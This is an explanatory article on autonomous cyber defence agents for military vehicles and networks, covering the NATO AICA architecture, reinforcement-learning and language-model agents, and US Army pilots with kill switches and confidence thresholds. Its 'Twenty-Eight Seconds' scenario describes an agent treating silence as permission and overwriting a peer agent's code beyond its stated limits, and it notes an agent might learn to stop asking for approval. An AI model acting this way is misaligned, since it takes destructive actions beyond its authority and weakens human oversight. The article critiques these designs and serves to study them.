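# Autonomous cyber defence agents on battlefield networks with little or no human oversight

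## What these agents are and where they would work

An autonomous cyber defence agent is software that monitors a computer or network, decides whether it is under attack, and acts to defend it without a person approving each step. Military researchers propose to install such agents on vehicles, ships, drones and the tactical networks that link them, to find and remove or disable enemy malware (hostile software). The fullest design comes from a NATO research group, IST-152, which named its version the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) describe the parts such an agent would need and how they connect, so that agents built in different countries could work together. They knew of no working agent with these abilities at the time. In *Autonomous Cyber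 Defence*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature, interviewed 23 experts and found no such system in operational use.

### A vehicle as a network of computers

A military vehicle carries several computers joined by shared wiring. Kott and colleagues describe a notional vehicle, which could equally be a drone or a ship. A vehicle management system steers it through a pilot or an autopilot. A navigation system supplies position and time, and sensors supply readings from outside. The battle management system shows operators where friends and foes are and relays changes to their orders. A communication system connects the vehicle to the outside world by radio or satellite. The payload is whatever the vehicle is there to carry, such as a weapon, a camera, jamming equipment or plain cargo. All of these exchange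 data over one or more buses, which are the vehicle's internal data lines. Some buses use older military and industrial protocols, but control systems are moving quickly to ordinary internet protocols.

Malware can get into such a vehicle without a radio link. In the group's worked example, an enemy has loaded it onto the equipment that mechanics plug in during routine maintenance. It crosses into the vehicle management system, waits until the mechanics disconnect, and probes the other computers to find the battle management system. From there it tries to reach the radio.

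In this field, a contested network is one that an enemy is jamming or listening to, or has already broken into. Jamming can cut a vehicle off from help by blocking its signals, and if the enemy is listening, a commander who fears detection may order radio silence. Malware on board can also cut the vehicle off, and Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, expects sophisticated malware to disable or fake a system's communications as one of its first moves. Ordinary cyber defence depends on those communications because sensors send data to a central office, where analysts study it and send back a remedy.

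In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) reserve the agents for command systems deployed in combat, communication systems, weapons, and the automation that runs a ship or other platform. They argue that these systems need autonomous defence because communication links break, experts are scarce and attacks are fast. They leave office systems, and command systems in peacetime, to central monitoring by people.

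### Detecting, acting, and who approves the action

Software that detects attacks is old and common, but software that chooses and carries out a response is much rarer. Lohn and colleagues call these autonomy for detection and autonomy for action. In their literature review, they counted five times as many applications of reinforcement learning (a training method described below) to detection as to response. They illustrate the gap between detection and response with HermeticWiper, malware that Russia released in Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it and published its signatures within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

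The line between these agents and existing tools is not sharp. Kott describes AICA as "a doer, not merely a watcher", but he grants that existing tools already block suspicious connections and quarantine files. In his account, they cannot weigh options, carry out a multi-step response against an opponent who adapts, or repair the damage afterwards. Companies also sell scripted "playbooks", which run a fixed sequence of actions when triggered. Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, regards these as still some distance from autonomy.

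Once software can act, its users must decide how much control a person keeps. A human in the loop must approve an action before the agent takes it. A human on the loop watches the agent act by itself and can stop it. In the third case, nobody is watching, either by design or because the link is down.

AICA can move between these categories. Kott and colleagues require that a remote controller be able to observe and direct the agent, modify its actions and update its software, but they accept that this will often be impossible. The same agent could therefore start a mission under supervision and lose it an hour later with no change to its programming. The controller may also be an automated command node (the remote station that directs the agents when a link exists) rather than a person, so a working link does not guarantee that a human is on the loop.

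Lohn and colleagues suggest grading autonomy by the complexity of the action and the impact of a mistake, much as engineers grade driverless cars. An agent might scan freely but need permission to wipe a computer. Most of the people they consulted saw partial autonomy as a necessary stage before fuller autonomy. Lohn and colleagues also point out that human defenders rarely have complete freedom to act either.

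### From sensing to action

The AICA architecture divides the agent's work into functions that run in order. The first is sensing, in which the agent gathers data about itself and the protected system (the computers, network or platform it defends), such as bus traffic, log entries and the results of routine checks. It then compares this data with stored or learned patterns to identify the state of the world, meaning the system's condition and whether something is wrong. The agent can seldom know this fully or accurately, so it has to infer part of it.

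Suppose a routine check shows that a system file has changed, because its hash, a short digital fingerprint, no longer matches the record. The planning function searches a set of possible responses for actions that would improve the situation. It may propose several plans, including doing nothing. Action selection then ranks the plans by factors such as resource use, speed and risk, checks them against the agent's current goals, removes unsuitable steps and adds precautions. If the vehicle is in combat, Kott and colleagues expect a short plan that restores the file from a backup. If it is parked at base and facing a known attack that its software already resists, they suggest that the agent can investigate. It might plant a fake password file and wait to see whether the intruder opens it, which would help to identify the attacker.

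The execution function carries out the chosen plan with a system administrator's privileges. It should run each action completely or not at all. The agent then checks whether each step ran, and makes an adjustment if any result is something other than "done". It also checks whether the system changed as the plan intended, since a command can run correctly and still have a bad effect. The group left the question of how an agent should rewrite a plan halfway through to later research. Kott adds that in an emergency, when there is no time to deliberate, the agent may fall back on simple rules that pair a condition with an action.

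Learning and collaboration support this sequence. The agent compares its results with its goals and revises its stored knowledge. It can also ask other agents, the command node or a person for information, or negotiate a joint plan with them. A vehicle might have one master agent that commands simpler ones in each subsystem, or a group of equals that coordinate among themselves. A group of equals has no single point of failure but is harder to coordinate. Under both arrangements, messages can reveal the agents to the malware, which will try to destroy them, so an agent may have to stay silent and work alone.

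The actions available at the end of this chain differ greatly in what they can cost the people who depend on the system. Checking the integrity of files or scanning for malware changes almost nothing. Decoys, such as a false web page or a fake password file with an alarm attached, add something to the system without removing anything its users need. Moving a service to a different network port is a little riskier, because legitimate software has to find it again. Beyond these lie the disruptive actions, the defensive steps that can take away a function its users need:

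- stopping a process or ending a connection;
- restoring a file or a whole machine to an earlier state;
- reinstalling software;
- quarantining or deleting programs and data;
- isolating a computer from the rest of the network.

In the maintenance example, the agents finish by isolating their own subsystems on the parked vehicle's buses and starting automatic recovery. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks will come during a mission, when the agents may have to help a vehicle keep operating with reduced capabilities.

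### How developers build them

The architecture does not prescribe a technique. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks by replaying attacks, lists four: scripts with a fixed order of actions, planners that reason over a model of the network, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents based on large language models. Recent research has concentrated on the last two.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step *t*, the agent receives an observation of the network, chooses an action *a*ₜ, and receives a numerical reward *r*ₜ and a new observation. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A designer might subtract points for every infected computer and for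 every service that stops. The reward is the agent's only measure of good defence, so the designer's choice of points strongly affects what it learns to do.

Agents train in simulations, which researchers call gyms, because letting an untrained agent practise on a live network is too risky. CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, is the best known in this field because it is public and was designed with defence in mind. A series of competitions, the CAGE Challenges, uses it. The second challenge simulated thirteen computers, each treated as little more than clean or infected. The defender had 62 observations and 158 possible actions, chiefly monitoring, cleaning and setting up decoys. By comparison, Lohn and colleagues note that a modest real network of ten computers, each with ten programs that have ten security settings apiece, already offers a thousand actions. CAGE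 Challenge 4 moved to a team of defenders, each responsible for a different part of the network.

A language-model agent is built on a model already trained on very large amounts of text. It receives a written description of the situation, and its output selects a software tool to run. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, put such agents into CAGE Challenge 4, with a protocol for communicating with agents trained by reinforcement learning. They did so because reinforcement learning takes a lot of resources, its decisions are not always explainable, and what an agent learns on one network may not carry over to another. A language model can at least generate a written explanation of its actions, but a readable explanation does not prove that the action was right.

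Some agents combine the two methods. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), a language model designs the rewards, and a conventional agent trains on them. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) divides the work by level and uses a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory to compare a language model that only plans with one that also controls the individual moves. The language models receive no further training for the task.

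An agent's size matters more on a vehicle than in a laboratory. Lohn and colleagues note that an agent must not exhaust the computers it is defending, and that moving its decisions to a distant data centre exposes the link to interference. The neural networks inside the winning CAGE 2 agent had 20,938 adjustable numbers in total, while even compact language models have thousands of times as many.

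### Origins, and the line between defence and attack

On 4 August 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, publicly demonstrated the idea in Las Vegas with a hacking contest that had no human players. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, seven machines searched unfamiliar software for flaws, patched their own copies and looked for weaknesses in their opponents' copies. They scored points for protecting their hosts and keeping the software working. DARPA's archived record shows 96 rounds. Ko treats the event as proof that cyber autonomy was feasible. However, the contestants repaired flaws in software, whereas AICA is meant to fight malware that has already got in. Lohn and colleagues also found almost no machine learning among the 2016 entries.

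IST-152 began work the following month. It released a first version of its architecture in 2018 and the revised version in September 2019. An international working group has since continued the project.

These agents are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense of machines that select targets and apply force to them. The January 2023 text of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an updated directive has been ordered, so this exclusion could change. The exclusion determines which rules apply but does not imply that the agents are safe, because software that shuts down a vehicle's steering or radio in battle can endanger its crew without firing anything.

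The field nonetheless takes its terms for human control from the weapons debate. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 contrasts "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report. The latter arrangement is familiar from cyber defence, but in the targeting doctrine the action is a strike on a target.

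Offensive cyber agents are more closely related. They break into other people's systems, which the published designs for defensive agents rule out to varying degrees. Lohn and colleagues confine their agents to the network under defence. Ko likewise excludes "hack-back", in which a victim retaliates against the source of an attack. Kott and colleagues permit destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides, and allow it to copy itself only to friendly machines and only under exceptional conditions. But their chapter on execution also lists measures to annoy an intruder, to identify him and, "under some circumstances, even attack", without saying what those circumstances are. Training makes defensive and offensive agents harder still to separate, because a defender needs an opponent to practise against. Lohn and colleagues could not tell whether anyone can build a capable defensive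 agent without first building a capable attacker.

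## The case for letting agents act alone

The case for autonomy comes mainly from Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, Paul Théron of the French company Thales, and their colleagues in IST-152, who designed AICA. They argue that autonomous agents are necessary because a vehicle in combat will usually have no expert to call on, and malware left alone there can get people killed. This argument does not depend on the software being a more skilful defender than a human expert. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) gives most of the reasons, including the number of machines an enemy can target and the mental load on soldiers who already have other work. It concludes that an autonomous agent is "a necessity on the battlefield of the future".

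### The premises

The group assumes that enemy malware will get in. Kott and colleagues consider the probability too high to ignore, citing a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office. The review found that nearly all major weapon programmes operationally tested between 2012 and 2017 had mission-critical weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, expect intrusions through suppliers, maintenance contractors, and the connections a vehicle makes before and after a mission. Because AICA is meant to fight malware that has already got in, the group also assumes that at least one computer on board is infected or under suspicion. That assumption sets the scope of the research but is not evidence of how often a particular alarm is real.

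Agents will also lose their links to experts, because the enemy will jam them or a commander will silence them. Theron and colleagues add that some links will still work but carry traffic that nobody can trust. Kott expects the same interference to cut agents off from distant data centres, so the processors on board have to do all of the computing. The group assumes that communications will be lost and does not measure how often this happens.

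The group thinks it unrealistic to expect a vehicle's crew to do the work instead, because soldiers in a vehicle seldom have the skills and those who do will be busy fighting. Kott says the same of soldiers who can physically reach a robotic vehicle, and many such vehicles will have nobody near them. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, he adds that experts are becoming scarcer both for remote work and on site, while robots increase the number of systems designed to have no defender on board.

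In *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019) argue that if military devices multiply as consumer devices have, people will need software to help defend them. They call these devices the "Internet of Battlefield Things", which covers the sensors, radios, vehicles and computers that a force connects for a mission. To suggest its future size, they cite counts of 2 billion consumer devices in 2006 and 15 billion in 2015, and a forecast of 200 billion for 2020. The argument depends heavily on the two growing in the same way, and an army buys radios more slowly than households buy gadgets. Kott's own projection is that a million devices per square kilometre is a reasonable expectation for a brigade fighting in a large city, where its equipment would mingle with that of civilians and the enemy.

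The last premise is speed. De Lucia and colleagues expect attacks to come too often and too fast for people to respond, which would require decisions in near real time. In 2019, Théron and Kott forecast malware that would pick its own targets once inside and plan its attack on the spot. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), a research agenda in a US military cyber journal, described AI agents as already planning and carrying out complex tasks in both attack and defence. That makes the forecast more credible, but it does not show that such malware has run on a tactical vehicle, where power and computing are scarce.

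### From the premises to a permanent agent

The argument for putting defence software on the vehicle itself is that the alternatives fall short. Stronger barriers at the edge of the network are not enough if malware gets in. Experts at headquarters cannot help if the radio is silent, and the crew cannot help if they are absent or fighting. Recruiting more experts does not close the gap while the number of devices grows faster than the number of experts, and an expert who does reach the vehicle's systems may do so after the damage is done.

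That software also has to be in place from the start. In one version of the group's maintenance example, the malware becomes active only on the battlefield. Headquarters could not send an agent after the first alarm, because the enemy has cut the link it would need. A commander who wants the agent to delete or quarantine software in an isolated vehicle must also grant that authority before the vehicle leaves. Kott and colleagues therefore require an agent that stays on the platform permanently, works without outside support when it must, and can take destructive actions within rules of engagement. The agent need not keep learning throughout. In the most cautious of their options, it relies during a mission entirely on knowledge that its developers loaded beforehand.

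These premises justify different amounts of autonomy. Broken communication links justify it only while they are broken, and Kott and colleagues expect agents to work under human control when ordered to and when conditions permit. The need for speed and the shortage of experts remain even when the links work, so they support an agent that always acts without human approval. Recent research relies on these two reasons. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes defence-funded work on military platforms, which British, American and Canadian defence research bodies have supported through a formal collaboration since 2024. The work's stated goal is full autonomy, for faster responses and less human intervention. In his 2018 paper, Kott allows for slightly more human control. He expects direct control of intelligent agents to become impossible,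 or to be limited to deciding whether to take a specific destructive action.

The group softened its language about the stakes over time. In 2018, Theron and colleagues wrote that without such agents a NATO command and intelligence network "will not survive" an encounter with a determined and technically sophisticated enemy. In the 2019 architecture report, the group claimed only that the agents would make such networks "more likely to survive". Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar were more doubtful in an appendix to that report. They left open whether agents would be worth the extra training, changes to procedure and certification in systems that have unreliable links and also need accurate decisions under all conditions.

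The need for autonomous agents does not show that anyone can build them. Kott acknowledged in 2018 that operating intelligently on a real battlefield was beyond the AI of the time. In 2019, Théron and Kott estimated that daily military use was 10 to 15 years away, which would put it between 2029 and 2034.

### Twenty-eight seconds

The architecture report illustrates the argument with a scenario from De Lucia and colleagues titled "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA". Three defensive agents, Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23, each run on a separate device, which could be as small as an Android phone. All three are under one command node. Red-35 is enemy malware on the device that Blue-17 defends.

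| Elapsed time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Blue-17 starts monitoring network traffic and scanning logs |
| 0.1 s | Red-35 gets into the device and Blue-17 misses it |
| 0.2 s | Red-35 starts work and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 s | Blue-17 suspects an intrusion and asks the command node for instructions |
| 3 s | The command node has not answered, so Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
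| 5 s | Both peers receive the request |
| 10 s | Neither peer's answer has arrived, and Blue-17 stops waiting |
| 12 s | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
| 23 s | A late reply from Blue-23 arrives, with an invalid signature |
| 28 s | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code |
| 28.3 s | Blue-17 puts a copy of itself on Blue-23's device |

The times in the scenario are invented. De Lucia and colleagues say that they illustrate only the order of events, not the speed of any real hardware or software, so the scenario is not evidence that people are too slow. It is useful because its decisions show what the designers think an isolated agent should do when it is unsure.

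Blue-17 spends nearly ten of the first twelve seconds waiting for answers. The command node gets less than three seconds, in which a person could hardly read the alert, let alone judge it. Only an automated command node could reply in time, even over a perfect link, so the scenario in effect excludes a human decision before any jamming begins.

When nobody replies, Blue-17 treats the silence as permission to proceed. The architecture contains the same rule in general form. An agent that finds a suspicious application asks the command node whether to delete it, and decides locally if no answer comes. A designer could have chosen the opposite default, which would forbid drastic action without a reply. De Lucia and colleagues note that a learning agent that seldom gets a reply might learn that asking is fruitless and stop asking, which they call undesirable.

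De Lucia and colleagues write that a fully autonomous agent must be highly confident both that it has detected an attack and that its response is right, since a false positive can deny the mission an essential communication. For cases of low or moderate confidence, they suggest an agent that refers the decision to a human analyst. Blue-17 is not confident, but jamming has blocked its attempt to refer the decision. It therefore starts with a mild response, diverting Red-35 into a honeypot, a decoy environment where it can observe what the malware does. This is the most persuasive part of the scenario, because an unsure agent picks a step that contains the threat with little disruption to the device's owner.

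Blue-17's treatment of Blue-23 is harder to defend. At 23 seconds, Blue-17 concludes from one late message with a bad signature that Blue-23 may be compromised. Five seconds later, without any further check, it acts as though this were certain. But a message garbled by jamming would also fail the signature test. Overwriting Blue-23 is also hard to reconcile with the group's own rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides. The software managing Blue-23's device does verify Blue-17's cryptographic credentials before allowing the overwriting, but this confirms only who is making the request, not whether it is justified. De Lucia and colleagues suggest elsewhere that an agent might need approval from a number of peers before it copies itself to another device. In this scenario, the only other peer is Blue-19, and nothing from it ever arrives.

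### The concession and the answer to it

Kott and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee that an agent's actions will preserve the functions and data of the computers it defends. An action may "break" the computer, disable important software, or corrupt or delete data. Developers will try to keep this risk small, but Kott and colleagues write that the remaining risk "has to be balanced against the death or destruction caused by the enemy" if the agent does not act. Kott had made the same concession and given the same answer in 2018.

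Kott and colleagues make a similar argument when they discuss "good viruses", an old proposal for benevolent programs that spread by themselves, which security experts criticised and rejected. They reply that AICA differs because its copying is limited, and that the old objections do not apply in military settings. They add that any remaining drawbacks must be weighed against what the enemy will do if the agent is not available.

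The first passage compares taking an action with not taking it, while the second compares having an agent with having none. A commander could reasonably believe that a vehicle is safer with AICA and still think AICA was wrong to shut down the radio on a particular occasion. "Death or destruction" is the worst outcome, not the usual one, since some malware only steals information. An agent that doesn't take a drastic step can still take milder ones, as Blue-17's honeypot shows.

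### Weighing one harm against another

Kott and colleagues require the agent to have some means of assessing the risks and benefits of a destructive action, and to decide accordingly. They supply no formula, but elementary decision theory has one that fits their reasoning:

act if *p* × *H* > *B*

Here *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *H* is the harm the action averts if the attack is real, and *B* is the harm the action itself does to the protected system. The action does this harm whether or not the attack is real. Dividing both sides by *H* shows that the agent should act when *p* is greater than *B*/*H*.

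Suppose an agent on a parked vehicle is considering whether to isolate one computer. Let *H* be 100, in arbitrary units, and *B* only 5, because nobody needs the computer just then. The agent should isolate it whenever the probability of a real attack is above 5%. An alarm with a 20% chance of being real meets that threshold, since 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 5. Now suppose the same vehicle is in the middle of an engagement and its crew depends on that computer, so *B* rises to 60 and the threshold to 60%. The agent should then leave the computer alone after the same alarm, because 20 is less than 60.

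Combat increases both the harm that malware can do and the harm of losing a computer, and the rule depends on the ratio between them. If *H* rose to 600 in the engagement while *B* rose to 60, the threshold would be 10%, not far from where it started. The group's appeal to the military setting, where lives are at stake, therefore does not by itself favour action. The threshold also depends on whether the action works. If isolating the computer stops the malware only half the time, the harm averted falls from 100 to 50. The threshold on the parked vehicle then doubles to 10%, and in the engagement, with *B* at 60, no level of certainty would justify isolation.

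When the agent has several options, it should choose the one with the largest surplus, *p* × *H* − *B*. If there is a 70% chance that an attack in mid-engagement is real, isolating the computer yields 70 − 60 = 10. A honeypot that averts only half the harm, but with *B* = 5, yields 35 − 5 = 30. Blue-17's cautious first move is therefore the right one under these numbers.

### The cost of waiting for a reply

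Before acting, Blue-17 also had the option of waiting, and the rule needs two more quantities to cover it. Let *q* be the chance that a reply arrives in time, and *D* the extra harm that real malware does during the wait. Assume, generously, that any reply is correct. Assume also that the agent will go ahead if none comes, as AICA would. Waiting is then worthwhile if

*q* × (1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *D*

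The left side is the harm a reply can prevent by sparing the vehicle a needless action, which happens only if the reply arrives and the alarm is false. The right side is the harm the delay causes if the attack is real.

In the engagement, if *p* is 70%, *B* is 60 and the harm from delay is 10, the right side is 7 and the left side is 18 times *q*. The agent should therefore wait only if the chance of a reply is better than about 39%. For the parked vehicle, where *B* is 5, the left side can never exceed 1.5, so the agent should not wait even if a reply is certain. An agent that followed this arithmetic would consult people about its most disruptive actions and take the least disruptive ones without asking.

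In the IST-152 argument, jamming, radio silence and the shortage of experts all lower *q*, and fast malware raises *D*. The expectation that malware will get in raises *p*, but how much it does so for a single alarm depends on how many false alarms the detector produces. "Death or destruction" is a claim that *H* is very large. All these premises favour acting at once, but the concession about breaking friendly computers, which is *B*, counts against it. So the case is strong wherever *B* is small, and for actions that can cripple a vehicle it depends on whether the agent can estimate these numbers.

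### What the agent cannot know well

An agent has to guess the probability of an attack, and the enemy can influence that guess. Kott expects an agent on the battlefield to work from a few observations that may be wrong or deliberately misleading. Malware inside the operating system can also feed false readings to the software looking for it. For this reason, De Lucia and colleagues want the agent to run outside the operating system but on the same physical device, so that it can still see the files. That would help against forged readings, but even accurate readings can be ambiguous.

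*H* depends on the malware's purpose, which a changed file or an odd connection seldom reveals, and on the enemy's next move. In an appendix to the architecture report, Théron warns against countermeasures that stop the malware briefly but risk provoking a fatal retaliation later. In such a case, the action averts less harm than it seems to and may cause some of its own.

Kott and colleagues are not optimistic that an agent can estimate the harm of its own action, even though its own side designed the vehicle. Their chapter on learning calls it "extremely unlikely" that anyone can build a sufficiently complete model of how actions change the state of a computer or a network. In their planning example, a vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed, and the agent has picked up an unfamiliar radio transmission. The agent can do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the entire computer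 system. Its model predicts that shutting down the radio may cause a weapon system to malfunction. If the model lacked that connection, the agent would underestimate the harm of shutting down the radio.

The group suggests that an agent could discover some of these connections by experiment. On a parked vehicle, it might close a network port, record what stops working, and reopen the port, though the group thinks this inappropriate in most military situations. The agent would learn which functions an action removes, but not how much they matter in a fight, which depends on the mission and can change by the minute. Commanders can rank the vehicle's systems by importance beforehand, and the architecture allows for this, but an agent that has lost its link may be working from old orders. The chapter on learning describes a simple scoring method in which the agent judges a situation only by signs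 of enemy activity, so a vehicle with every computer switched off would score well. The chapter presents this method only as an illustration and calls it "not really workable".

An isolated agent is no better able to estimate *q* and *D*. Blue-17 cannot distinguish a jammed link from a slow one, and Blue-23's answer arrives thirteen seconds after Blue-17 has stopped waiting. The damage Red-35 could do in those seconds depends on its purpose, and Blue-17 lacks that information too.

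Combat makes all of these estimates rougher. Back at base, the architecture lets the agent wait while its planning function produces more and better plans. In an urgent situation, the agent takes one of the first plans, so it spends the least time working out what an action will break when a loss would be most dangerous to the crew.

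## The case for keeping people in the decision

If an agent cannot predict what its actions will break, a person could make that judgement. US Army Cyber Command and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) take roughly this view, and want agents to start under close supervision and gain freedom one task at a time. A stricter view is that armed forces should not field agents with the freedom IST-152 describes, or should field them only under binding rules. This dispute was hypothetical in June 2023, when Lohn and colleagues found no such system in operation, but by October 2026 the US Army had agents working on its own networks.

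### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for cyber work. According to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*, the team of eight to ten soldiers and civilians has trained agents to reproduce human workflows in about 45 days. It has avoided the leading commercial models to show that the Army can build such agents itself.

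The command trains each agent for a job that people already do, such as data engineer, host analyst or exploitation analyst. An agent must pass a job-qualification check before it joins a mission, according to TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. Staff who find an error correct the agent's approach and retrain it. The agents first worked in an isolated test environment and later on the Army's part of the Pentagon's worldwide network. By October the command had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, MeriTalk (2026) reported. The command uses agents for both attack and defence.

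On 12 October 2026 the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that all of this work still had a human in the loop. Ceder reported for Military Times that a governance board inside the command decides for each task whether an agent may do it unsupervised. The board could, for example, let an agent write reports alone but require approval before the same agent changes a firewall.

Eubank also said that the agents check in with their human team daily, which suggests that people don't approve every action for at least some of the work. He told the same conference that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, one daily check covers about three months of a person's work, so the reviewer has to sample it or judge only the result. That may be good enough for an analysis that nobody has acted on yet, but it would be far too late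 if the agent had spent the day isolating computers.

For now, much of the agents' work is monitoring. SC Media counted 17 groups of agents that scan the network every day. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), the command's own account of a separate set of AI tools, describes a similar division of labour, in which the software identifies a threat and alerts a soldier, who decides how to intercept it. Eubank's firmest limit is that no agent may accept operational risk on its own behalf.

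Eubank has also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and credited a tight framework, according to The Vanguard USA, which relayed a report by the news site DefenseScoop. This is weak evidence about what the agents would do with more freedom, because an agent with few permissions, whose work people keep checking, has little opportunity to stray. The remark also does not address cases where an agent stays within its permissions but makes a bad decision. Eubank intends to reduce the guardrails step by step, and each reduction puts the agents into conditions that the earlier record does not cover.

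### Project Griffin

Through Project Griffin, part of a programme that began with war games, the Army is trying to move from detecting attacks to responding to them. On 27 April 2026 the Army hosted 14 senior cybersecurity executives at the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has said companies worked through a scenario in which an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once.

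The solicitation, issued in August, is for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the system must take in security alerts in near real time and separate genuine threats from false positives. When the evidence passes a set threshold, it must order a response, such as isolating a computer or blocking traffic. Existing security tools carry out the order, and the system opens or updates a service ticket to record every action.

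People keep control mainly through settings. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports that administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit "confidence thresholds", which determine what level of response the system may use. They must also have a master kill switch that stops pending high-level actions within seconds, and an undo function that reverses commands the agents have triggered. The permitted commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. If the Army lets the system act within those settings without approval, people will supervise its actions ("on the loop") rather than approve each one ("in the loop"). Pugh has described responses made together with a human operator, and "perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

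A kill switch can prevent only actions the agent has not yet taken. An undo command can remove a firewall block, but it cannot deliver a message that the block stopped an hour earlier. On an office network the sender can usually send the message again, but on a battlefield network it may be a warning of incoming fire, which is useless an hour late.

The confidence threshold depends on how many alarms are real, which a detection rate alone does not reveal. Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI monitoring platform, detected 87% of malicious activity as a prototype, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025), and Pugh put the figure at roughly 90% in October 2026. Suppose that a network produces a million events, of which 100 are malicious, and that a detector catches 87 of them. If it also flags one in every thousand harmless events, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only 8% of its alarms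 are real. (These numbers are illustrative, since neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate.)

An 8% chance of infection is enough to justify isolating the idle computer on the parked vehicle, where the threshold under the previous section's rule was 5%. But an agent that followed that rule for every alarm could isolate about a thousand healthy computers to deal with 87 infected ones. The rule applies to one action at a time, and losing a thousand computers at once would probably do more than a thousand times as much harm as losing one. An administrator who sets a threshold for Griffin would therefore also need to limit how many machines it can isolate in a given period.

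The solicitation was open for a week and drew 108 submissions. The Army narrowed them to ten companies and planned to announce two awards on Friday 16 October. The winners were Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*, and the pilot is worth a combined $2.6 million. A pilot of this size commits the Army to very little. The Army still has to decide which responses the agents may carry out, or as Eubank put it, "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

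### Accreditation and the ranking of actions

Brian Hermann is in charge of buying cyber tools at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides networks and computing for the whole Pentagon. He thinks AI could eventually do 75% to 80% of a defensive operator's routine work, MeriTalk reported. He does not want to keep a person in the loop permanently, and argues that adversaries' use of AI will require tools that make some defensive decisions immediately. Under his plan, people would at first review and approve every response rule the AI proposes, then let some rules take effect immediately once they are comfortable with the results.

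Hermann says the Pentagon is not ready for that at scale, because it does not yet know how to accredit such decisions. To accredit a system, an official examines it, accepts the remaining risk and authorises its use. The official would need reason to be confident that the AI will decide well and that an enemy has not hijacked it. Hermann worries most about poisoning, in which an attacker changes how an AI responds by corrupting the data it learns from. He also wants systems that keep learning from the Pentagon's own data and adapt to new threats, which makes accreditation harder still, because such a system may behave differently a month after an official has examined it.

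In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot copy the way attackers use AI. Attackers face mostly technical problems, such as finding a working exploit, while defenders have to satisfy everyone who depends on the system and may break something those people need. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he advises defenders to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the lowest-risk ones first. These are often tasks in which the software advises a person without acting on the system.

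In 2023, Lohn and colleagues proposed grades of autonomy for cyber defence agents, each with its own testing requirements. The grade would vary with the threat, as the American DEFCON levels of military readiness do. They left open whether an emergency should give an agent more freedom, and whether some actions should always need a person's authorisation.

Any such ranking needs evidence that a supposedly low-risk action really is low-risk, and Chismon says this research has not yet been done. An agent might, for example, propose closing a network port that seems unused. He suggests having AI study traffic logs until the organisation can show that it knows every route by which clients connect. But logs record only past traffic, so a port that serves a backup radio might show none until the main radio fails. He also suggests having AI take a program apart to find every network call it could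 ever make, which would reveal the backup radio's use of the port. No method can do this exactly for every possible program, but a cautious analysis can err towards listing too many calls rather than too few.

This approach may suit a military vehicle better than an office, because the vehicle has a fixed set of programs and its owner can forbid unapproved changes. But the harm an action does changes with the mission, so a single list of approved actions would be too strict for a parked vehicle or too loose for one in combat.

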